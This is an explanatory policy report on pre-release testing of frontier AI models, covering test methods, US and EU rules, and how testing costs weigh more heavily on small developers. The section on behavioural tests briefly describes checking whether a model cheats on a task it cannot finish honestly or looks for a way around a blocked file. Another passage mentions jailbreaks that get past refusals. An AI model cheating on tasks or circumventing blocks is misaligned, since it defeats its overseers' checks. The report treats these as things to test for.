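# Trade-offs in pre-release testing of AI models: cost, who conducts the tests, and downstream responsibility

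## What pre-release testing is and who takes part

Pre-release testing of an AI model means measuring what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold, before people outside the company that made it can use it. Testers look mainly for capabilities that could cause harm that is hard to undo, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A few companies began the practice voluntarily. As of December 2026, the European Union requires it for the most capable models, US states have started to regulate what companies disclose about it, and the US government runs its own tests by agreement with the companies.

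A developer is a company that trains a model or substantially extends an existing model's abilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier model is a general-purpose model, usable for many kinds of task, that is at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps rising, lawmakers usually define frontier models by training compute. A threshold is the amount of training compute or developer revenue above which a legal duty applies.

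### From the end of training to release

Alder, a hypothetical developer, has finished the main training of a model called Alder-1. Alder still has to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and its testers usually start on early versions during this work.

Testers begin with capability tests. Each is an evaluation, meaning a test or set of tests that measures a property of a model or system. Some are sets of questions, such as why a laboratory procedure with a virus failed, and a program marks the model's answers against an answer key. Others are practical tasks. For example, testers give the model a copy of a company's computer network, some tools and a time limit, and record how far into the network it gets.

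The score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. Suppose Alder-1 breaks into the practice network in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will most likely record a failure, but twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Better tools and clearer instructions also raise the score. So a reader who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model or the test was weak.

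Safeguards that keep users from getting harmful help complicate the measurement further. They consist of the model's trained refusals, filters that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring. If a model declines a question about nerve agents, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered, and a determined user may later find a way past the refusal. Capability testers therefore prefer a version with the safeguards off. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with models that have reduced or removed safeguards.

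Other evaluations test how a model tends to behave. Alder's testers might give the model a programming task that it cannot complete honestly and see whether it cheats, or block its access to a file and see whether it looks for a way around the block.

All of these tests find only what their writers thought to look for. Alder therefore also brings in people to misuse the model in any way they can think of, a practice known by the military term red-teaming. A virologist tries to get it to plan a dangerous experiment, and a security researcher tries to use it for hacking. Their findings are less tidy than a score and depend heavily on who the experts are and how many days they have.

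Then Alder switches the safeguards back on and tests them. The testers look for jailbreaks, wordings or tricks that get a harmful answer out of a model that should refuse. They note how many hours of skilled work the first jailbreak took, how complete the harmful answer was, and whether the same trick works on every topic or only one. Alder's engineers fix what they can, and the testers try again.

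Alder's management then compares the results with the company's safety framework, which sets out in advance which findings call for which precautions. Management can release the model, add safeguards first, restrict access to selected customers, or withhold the model. Anthropic, a leading American developer, withheld its model Mythos from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, grants that this may have been responsible, but objects that the public is then "relying on the discretion of a small number of executives". A later management or another company may decide differently on the same evidence.

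On the day of release, Alder publishes a system card, which is a report on the tests, their results, and the company's reasons for thinking the release acceptable. Most people outside Alder will only ever learn about the testing from the system card.

Everything so far applies to a model that Alder keeps on its own servers. If Alder instead releases Alder-1 as an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and change them. Users can then remove the model's refusals and run it without Alder's filters, and Alder cannot recall the copies they have downloaded. The capability tests matter more in that case, and the safeguard tests much less.

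### Who builds on the model

Few people will use Alder-1 directly. A series of companies, called the value chain, links the developer to the final user. In this example, three more invented companies make up the rest of the chain.

Birch Medical buys access to Alder-1 and fine-tunes it for medicine, which means training the finished model further on clinical guidelines and anonymised patient notes. Cedar Software builds Birch's version into a program that summarises patient records and suggests drug doses. Dunmore Hospital buys the program, and its doctors use it on the wards. Birch, Cedar and Dunmore are all downstream companies, meaning they adapt, integrate or deploy a model that another company made. Dunmore is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

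These organizations know very different things. Alder tested its model for help with weapons and hacking, but had no reason to test whether it confuses milligrams with micrograms. Birch knows medicine, but it changed the model after Alder's tests and has never seen the version without safeguards. Cedar knows its own program and has the documents that Birch chose to pass on. Dunmore knows its patients and has a sales contract. If Birch's further training substantially extends the model's abilities, Birch also becomes a developer, with a developer's duties, but people disagree about how large the change must be.

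### Evaluations, audits and outside testers

An audit systematically checks a model, or the company that made it, against a standard or the company's own claims. Auditing the company is different from testing the model. An evaluation of Alder-1, for example, measures how often the model breaks into a practice network. An auditor of Alder checks whether the company ran that test when it had promised to in its framework, whether the staff who ran it could report a bad result without pressure from colleagues eager to launch, and whether the system card gives the score they recorded. Neither check replaces the other, because a careful company can still make a dangerous model, and a model from a careless company may be harmless only by luck.

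Audits also differ in depth. One auditor may read Alder's documents, interview its staff and take the test scores on trust, while another may rerun a sample of the tests. Both may conclude that "the company complied with its framework", but the conclusion is more reliable from the auditor who reran the tests. An audit's assurance level is how much a reader may rely on its conclusion, given what the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust.

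Public debate often conflates testing and auditing. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes "third-party assessment" as a family of related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify models or systems. The headline of Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, uses "auditors" for people whose work sounds closer to testing. Anyone reading a new rule therefore has to check what the outsider will examine rather than rely on the word "audit".

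An outside tester is any tester other than the developer, such as a government institute like CAISI, a private auditing firm, a non-profit, or a rival company. The usual argument for using one, set out by the Center for Democracy and Technology, is that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and bring expertise and approaches that the developer's staff may lack. Using an outside tester does not solve two problems that the same organisation warns about: good evaluations are "notoriously difficult" to build, and experts agree little on which risks matter most.

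Outside testers also depend on developers. METR, a non-profit that specialises in evaluating frontier models, gets access to models before release from OpenAI and Anthropic, and receives computing credits from the companies it works with. According to Hatheway, the private sector holds nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Hatheway wants a network of university and non-profit institutes with their own funding and computers. Until something like that exists, outside testers will usually need the developer's goodwill to test a model at all.

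### What the rules require in December 2026

Of the laws in force, only the EU's demands the test itself.

| Rule | Status | Testing | Disclosure and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Compulsory for the most capable models | Documents for regulators and downstream companies |
| California SB 53 | In force | As far as the developer's own framework promises it | Framework, plus a report with each new model |
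| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, main duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit |
| CAISI agreements | In operation | Voluntary, by government testers | Results inform the developer and the government |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Outside auditors, whose reports go to company boards |
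| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress | Evaluation by outsiders or government, with power to block a model | Differs from bill to bill |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category tied to training compute, to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing (roughly, red-teaming). The article does not specify when they must do this. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Developers can then release the model without a licence, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

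California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and issue a report when it deploys a new frontier model. The law doesn't list required tests, but the framework must cover how the company reviews a model before deployment, so a company that promises a test there and skips it has broken the law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends this design by pointing to what the report calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong methods, while late ones leave people unprotected. Letting companies design their own practices while requiring them to disclose the evidence at least gives lawmakers something to learn from. The weakness is that a developer can limit its duty to test by promising few tests. Ziosi partly concedes this by calling on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

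New York and Illinois have copied the template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* counts the Illinois bill, which the legislature sent to the governor on 26 June 2026, as the third law of its kind. All three states use the same thresholds (10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue), but only Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. The audit covers the company's compliance and need not take place before any particular release.

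The three laws also define the "catastrophic risk" that frameworks must address in nearly identical terms. It is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must result from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A wrong dose at Dunmore Hospital falls far short of this definition, so Alder can comply with all three laws without producing any of the information Dunmore's doctors need.

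No federal statute requires testing, and the government relies on agreements with developers. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, first announced in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has renegotiated those two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if needed, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

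Hatheway doubts that this is independent oversight, because CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The criticism of its scope is fair, but a tester with classified knowledge and a model stripped of its safeguards can learn things that a university institute could not. CAISI obtained that access without waiting for Congress.

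It is harder to tell how voluntary the federal arrangements are. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, which will determine what counts as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that the access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August but did not plan to publish it.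 When Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reviewed the matter in mid-October, the framework was still secret and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, concludes from two episodes that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, and it released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. The think tank, a frequent critic of this administration, allows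 that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two episodes are weak evidence of a licensing system, but a developer who watched them would hesitate to refuse a request for early access, regardless of what the order says.

The White House accord is less detailed. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and evaluators (the auditors by 31 December), and have their boards independently review the auditors' reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*,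 2026).

Three proposals before Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that all three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a compulsory system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would give the administration's current practice a legal basis. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July 2026, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, and presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance,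 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before the companies use them internally. Most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Any proposal that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

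### Three design questions

Whoever writes such rules has to decide how much testing to require, given what it costs and whether that cost burdens small developers more than large ones. They also have to decide whether developers or outsiders should run the tests, and who is responsible for a model once other companies have built on it.

These decisions affect one another. If Alder tests its own model, it already has the computers, the staff and the unrestricted version. An outside tester needs secure access, weeks of testing time before launch and support from Alder's engineers, so requiring outside testing raises the cost of every release. A large developer may barely notice the added cost, but it could determine whether a small one releases a frontier model at all. If lawmakers exempt the small developer for that reason, its customers may get a model that nobody has tested.

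It is cheaper for Alder to run the tests alone, but Birch Medical then receives a system card that no one else has checked. Birch can trust the card or repeat the tests with less money, less expertise in weapons and hacking, and no access to the version without safeguards. Holding Birch legally responsible for what the model does would make it answer for flaws it had no means of finding, while holding Alder responsible would make it answer for a medical model it neither made nor tested.

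## What testing costs and why it weighs more on small developers

Alder pays some testing costs once a year, however many models it releases, and others with every release. A small developer can save on the per-release costs by releasing less often, but it has to pay the yearly costs in full. This is the main reason to expect testing rules to weigh more on small companies. How much more depends on the size of each cost, and public price information is much more complete for some costs than for others.

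### The parts of the bill

Before anyone runs a test, Alder needs a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and which step they could not manage without its help. Specialists then build tests for that step. For biological weapons, they may need virologists to write questions that textbooks don't answer, and for hacking, they have to set up a practice network with realistic flaws. This work is a fixed cost, the same for a small model as for a large one. It recurs, though, because once every new model passes a test, Alder learns nothing from it and needs a harder one.

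Staff costs are partly fixed. Alder can hire extra red-teamers for a launch, but it needs a permanent core of people who know the tests. Legal costs are also partly fixed. The safety framework that the three state laws require and the yearly audit in Illinois are fixed costs, while each new model needs its own transparency report. Developers must also send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents, according to DLA Piper (2026).

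Alder pays for the computing needed to run the model through the tests at every release. This cost tends to rise with the model's capability, because a more capable model has to be tested on harder tasks and may take many more steps on each one.

A human trial measures how much the model helps a person. Testers might recruit a hundred people with no training in biology, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how well the two groups plan a laboratory task. The cost depends on how many people take part and how many weeks the trial runs, and hardly at all on the size of the developer. Alder would repeat the trial for a model that is clearly better at biology, but not for a minor update.

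Giving outside testers secure access also costs money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see a model's internals, how the company trained it and the company's decision records, and to interview staff. Auditors might have to read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rooms, connections and contracts are mostly fixed costs, but Alder's engineers have to spend time helping the testers in every round. There may be more rounds than launches, because Brundage and colleagues want fresh reviews after major changes to an AI system. They warn that changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

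Finally, testing may delay the launch. These parts add up to a simple formula for the cost of a year's testing:

**T = F + n·v + d·L**

T is the total cost for the year, and F is the fixed cost, which the developer pays however many models it releases. The developer releases n models in the year, and testing each one costs v. Testing delays launches by a total of d days over the year, and the developer loses L for each of those days.

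Only waiting time counts towards d. If Alder tests early versions while it is still teaching the model to follow instructions, those weeks don't count, because they don't delay the release. L includes the sales Alder misses while it waits and the later sales it loses when customers sign with a competitor in the meantime.

Dividing by n gives the cost per release, including F/n for the fixed cost. If F is $1.5 million, a developer with four releases a year pays $375,000 of it per release, and a developer with one release pays all of it. In practice v also varies, since a new flagship model needs every test and a small update may need only the automated ones.

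### What model runs cost

The best public data on testing costs is for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Many recent benchmarks test agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Each step requires at least one more call to the model, so these tests cost much more than sets of questions.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks. One run of 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. A single one of these tasks cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Running one agent on all the selected benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800, and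 all 242 runs together cost about $46,000.

Most of those runs allowed one attempt per task. A safety tester who wants to know whether a model can ever break into the practice network may need twenty attempts, which would cost twenty times as much.

Frontier models cost more to test. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, report what it cost in June 2026 to run three leading models of the time once through five benchmarks:

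| | GAIA | Commit0 | SWT-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multimodal | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 165 | 54 | 500 | 500 | 517 | 1,736 |
| Claude 5 | $1,305 | $674 | $735 | $715 | $2,270 | $5,699 |
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $300 | $460 | $760 | $1,453 | $3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $297 | $64 | $810 | $935 | $641 | $2,747 |

Claude 5 cost more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA, a test of general assistance, but slightly less on SWE-bench Verified. A developer therefore has to measure v for its own model and tests. Shi and colleagues point out that a team building an agent retests it after each change, so the developer will also pay more than once. Thirty passes over all five benchmarks with Claude 5 would cost about $171,000.

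*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) matched benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, while the price of running whichever model was then the best rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, because the newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Both can happen at once if, for example, computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one.

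Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. The estimate for software engineering is the weakest, since the main regression uses only 13 price points and the result is compatible with no fall in price.

A developer well behind the frontier should therefore find its model runs getting cheaper, since it is testing a level of performance that others reached earlier. Rising prices mostly affect companies at the frontier, which tend to have the most money. So model runs contribute little to the uneven burden, and cheaper computing will do little to remove it.

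### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Researchers have found two ways to cut the cost of agent benchmarks, by running fewer tasks or by stopping each task early.

Ndzomga's method uses only tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A task that all agents solve, or that none solve, cannot show which agent is better. In the statistical model behind the method, a task with pass rate p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, and the remaining tasks still ranked the agents in nearly the right order. Over the six benchmarks with cost data, the method saved about $447 per agent.

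The saving reduces the accuracy of scores more than that of rankings. Ndzomga tested several ways of choosing tasks under increasingly difficult conditions, such as predicting results for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The best methods kept a rank correlation of at least 0.90 throughout, where 1 means an identical order. They predicted 90% of the variation in full scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but only 54% with a random fifth of the agents held out. Ndzomga advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability.

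Safety testers usually need to know what a model can do in absolute terms. Alder's framework, for example, may call for extra safeguards once the model can break into a certain kind of network, regardless of how the model ranks among its competitors. The filter also discards the hardest tasks, which earlier agents nearly always failed. For a safety tester, the first success on one of those tasks may be the most important result of the round.

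Shi and colleagues keep all the tasks but stop a run once its outcome looks certain. They trained two small prediction programs on more than 21,000 records of earlier runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. For instance, an agent that keeps retrying the same edit after the same error message will probably fail. On three benchmarks, the method saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and its predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. On average, it changed an agent's score by only one or two percentage points.

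An error of two percentage points hardly matters when an agent solves 60% of software tasks, but if Alder-1 breaks into the practice network in 5% of attempts, the same error is 40% of the result. The programs also learn to recognize failure from older agents, so they may stop a new model just before it recovers in a way that no older model could. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing on agents that the programs had not seen, but those agents were doing ordinary software and office tasks, not dangerous ones.

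Even without these drawbacks, the savings would be small compared with the total cost of testing. A tester who could combine the two methods perfectly, dropping 58% of the tasks (Ndzomga's median) and then 26% of the remaining steps, would cut the $5,699 bill for Claude 5 to about $1,800. The $3,900 saved would pay for a few days of one specialist's time.

### Estimates of the whole bill

A serious investigation can use far more computing than a benchmark. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is about seventy times the price of the five benchmarks with Claude 5, and it excludes the cost of METR's staff. A routine pre-release assessment might need much less than this after-the-fact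 investigation, but the case shows that benchmark prices are a poor guide to the cost of open-ended work.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, attempted a fuller estimate of the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models. Those duties were stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation and differ from the final Act. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the analysis put internal evaluation at €362,500, the cost of five people for three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation added about €101,000, and technical documents and a quality management system (the company's written procedures for checking its own work) added €360,000.

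| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Compliance bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model takes 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its testing cost is only 1.7 times as high. This is largely because The Future Society assumed that document costs stay constant and that internal evaluation time grows by a third with every tenfold increase in compute. These assumptions are reasonable, but they mean the table is not independent evidence that testing costs are mostly fixed.

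The estimate is also out of date and probably too low. For internal evaluation, it includes salaries but not computing costs, and it assumes that the company already has a red team. A company without one would have to build it first. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules in the same document, although it assumed high salaries and allowed for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first.

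In 2021 the European Commission estimated the cost of its original proposal, which regulated "high-risk" AI systems such as hiring software and did not yet include duties for general-purpose models. The Future Society cites the Commission's figures as €20,000 to €30,000 for the technical documents of one high-risk system and roughly €330,000 for a quality management system.

People disagreed about whether to count the second figure. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes how Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included quality management in a much-discussed estimate of the Act's cost. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, so including them would be "misleading". Both could be right about different companies. An established manufacturer of medical devices already has a quality management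 system and would pay little extra, while a start-up would pay the whole €330,000. An estimate for the average company can therefore hide the difference between large and small companies.

The official figures for the US state laws are even less useful to a developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 includes $2.5 million in costs to the state, for the contractors, planning and staff that an agency expected to need for a project and report that the bill required.

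*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews official cost estimates for related rules. California's economists assumed that a company would need 120 hours to produce its first privacy risk assessment, at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. For a federal proposal that developers of the most advanced models report to the government every quarter, the Department of Commerce estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called the Commerce estimate far too low. Neither estimate includes testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

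Rinehart distrusts such numbers in general. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and they mostly produced higher figures than the officials had. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no data on what companies spend.

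The same article also shows why testing may cost small developers more. The official estimate assumes that a company's own employees do the work, but a small company may have to hire consultants. At Rinehart's market rate of $148 an hour, the same 120 hours cost $17,760. The small company would then pay 2.6 times as much as a company using its own employees, even before accounting for the difference in their budgets.

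None of these estimates prices human trials or secure access separately, and none includes the cost of delay. Anyone applying the formula to a real developer has to guess these costs or ask the developer for them.

### One bill on two budgets

This example uses invented numbers to compare two hypothetical developers. Elm releases one model a year and has a yearly budget of $20 million, while Alder releases four and has a budget of $5 billion. Both must run the same tests, and each release waits ten days for the results.

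| Illustrative figures | Alder | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Fixed cost, F | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost of releases, n·v | 4 × $250,000 = $1 million | 1 × $250,000 = $250,000 |
| Cost of delay, d·L | 40 × $1 million = $40 million | 10 × $20,000 = $200,000 |
| Total, T | $42.5 million | $1.95 million |
| Total as a share of budget | 0.85% | 9.75% |
| Share without delay | 0.05% | 8.75% |

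The fixed cost is 7.5% of Elm's budget but 0.03% of Alder's, because Alder's budget is 250 times as large. Alder would have to spend $375 million a year on fixed testing costs to match Elm's share.

Unlike the fixed cost of testing, the loss from each day of delay grows with a company's sales. In this example, delay costs about 1% of Elm's budget and 0.8% of Alder's, but it makes up 94% of Alder's total testing cost. Lawmakers would therefore help Alder most by making the process fast and setting a firm deadline, and Elm most by helping with the fixed cost, for example with ready-made tests or an exemption.

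Elm's loss per day could be much higher than the table assumes. If its investors have agreed to make their next payment only after launch, a month's delay might use up its remaining cash. Large companies seldom face that danger.

The example also assumes that both companies need the same tests. Elm might make a model with no knowledge of biology and skip the most expensive tests, and Alder will probably choose to spend far more than $1.5 million. These differences would narrow the gap, but they would have to be enormous to close it.

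### Audit fees after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Financial auditing provides data on a similar rule. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 required listed companies to assess their internal controls, meaning the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts, and to have an outside auditor report on that assessment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006) examined the effect on smaller companies by comparing the audit fees companies reported, tracking which companies left the stock market, and surveying 591 small companies that had complied with section 404, of which 158 replied.

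Among companies that had implemented section 404, those with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the $0.13 paid by companies worth more than $1 billion.

The Act did not cause most of that gap. Small companies had already paid proportionally more in 2003, before section 404 took effect. GAO also found that, among small companies, the 66 that had implemented section 404 paid $0.35 more per $100 of revenue than the roughly 2,200 that had not. This suggests a fee of about $0.79 without section 404, still six times what the largest companies paid with it. Even the $0.35 may not all be due to the Act, because the 66 were not a random sample. Some had volunteered, and others may have been worth more than $75 million earlier in the year, when regulators decided who had to comply. The reported fees also combine the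 audit of the accounts with the audit of the controls, and GAO could not separate them.

Fees to the auditor were only part of the cost. Of the small companies that answered the survey, 81% had hired another accounting firm or consultant to help them comply, paying between $3,000 and more than $1.4 million. Some said that their finance chief and accounting staff had spent up to 90% of their time on the Act before the first report. Almost half had postponed or cancelled improvements to their operations. Only 27% of the companies surveyed responded, and those that had struggled may have been more likely to do so. Still, the answers are consistent with a fixed cost, since a company with three accountants has to separate duties in the same way as one with three hundred.

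The number of companies that left the stock market rose from 143 in 2001 to 245 in 2004, and these companies were small by every measure. Of those that gave cost as a reason in 2004, about 58% mentioned the Act by name. Still, the 245 made up only 2% of listed companies, and many of them had gained little from being listed. GAO expected the costs to fall after the first year, once companies had documented their controls.

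The study supports a moderate version of the claim about AI. A uniform audit duty costs small companies more in proportion to their size and pushes a few of them out, but most adapt. AI testing could be harder on them because a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the developer has to repeat more of the tests and sometimes write new ones. A company's accounts change gradually, and an auditor can reuse much of the earlier work.

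### Apps and web vendors after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, provides evidence from software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

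In their explanation, a developer launches an app only if its expected revenue, r, is greater than the fixed cost of developing it, C. The GDPR raised this cost to C₁. It also lowered revenue by Δ, partly by restricting targeted advertising. The developer now launches only if r − Δ is greater than C₁, so the apps with the lowest expected revenue never appear. Developers of existing apps already know their revenue, so they compare it with the cost of complying with the law and withdraw the app if it earns too little.

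However, expected revenue is a poor guide to success. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law also removed apps that people would have wanted. If the success of AI companies is equally hard to predict, a cost that keeps out the least promising ones will keep out some that would have done well.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) reject the claim that apps disappeared because of the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and then carried out its first large-scale removal in ten years. Nearly 117,000 apps vanished in one day in late March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store showed no comparable drop, losing about a tenth of its apps in the period before the law and about a tenth afterwards. If the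 GDPR had made a third of all apps unprofitable, Apple's store should have shrunk sharply too.

This objection seriously weakens the evidence on apps that left, but it weakens the evidence on new apps less. Janßen and colleagues also have data from Apple, where the number of new apps per quarter likewise fell by about half by late 2018, and Google's clear-out cannot explain that drop. But the decline began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues reply that developers anticipated the law, which is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether that or a market that was filling up caused the early decline.

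Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had quit altogether. Its results show that some of the effect was real, but they do not come close to explaining the loss of a third of all apps. The comparison with AI testing is also imperfect, because testing rules raise costs without directly cutting a company's revenue from each customer.

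*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a 2023 study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg in *Management Science*, examined the law's effect on competition among the outside technology vendors that websites use, for example to show advertisements or count visitors. It tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and reports that their use of such vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of companies owned by Google and Facebook.

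These changes had faded in the overall market by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely. A rule may therefore shift the market towards large companies for longer when businesses expect regulators to enforce it.

Other companies stopped using the vendors in this study, regardless of how much the vendors had spent on compliance. AI developers could face the same problem. If Birch Medical worries about its own legal position, it may choose a model from Alder, whose system card runs to hundreds of pages, over an equally safe one from Elm. Elm could lose the sale even if the law exempted it from testing.

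### When training costs dwarf testing costs

Supporters of testing rules reasonably reply that a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it. The Future Society's figures support this for the largest models. Even if testing cost twenty times its estimate, the bill would be less than 1.5% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

The reply holds even with a much lower estimate of training costs. The Future Society counts the full purchase price of the chips, although a company can reuse them for other models. Estimates from the debate over SB 53 put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the high tens of millions of dollars, and the same compliance bill is roughly 2% of that. For developers at this level, testing is a minor expense, and delay is the more serious problem.

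For smaller models, the reply depends on an assumption about salaries. The Future Society took half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, about €41 million, and used that figure for models of every size. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it makes up two thirds of the total investment. A developer that trained the same model with a tenth of those staff costs would have invested about €23 million, and the compliance bill would rise from 1.34% of the investment to 3.5%. For a developer that trained a capable model for €5 million, the same bill would be 16% of the investment.

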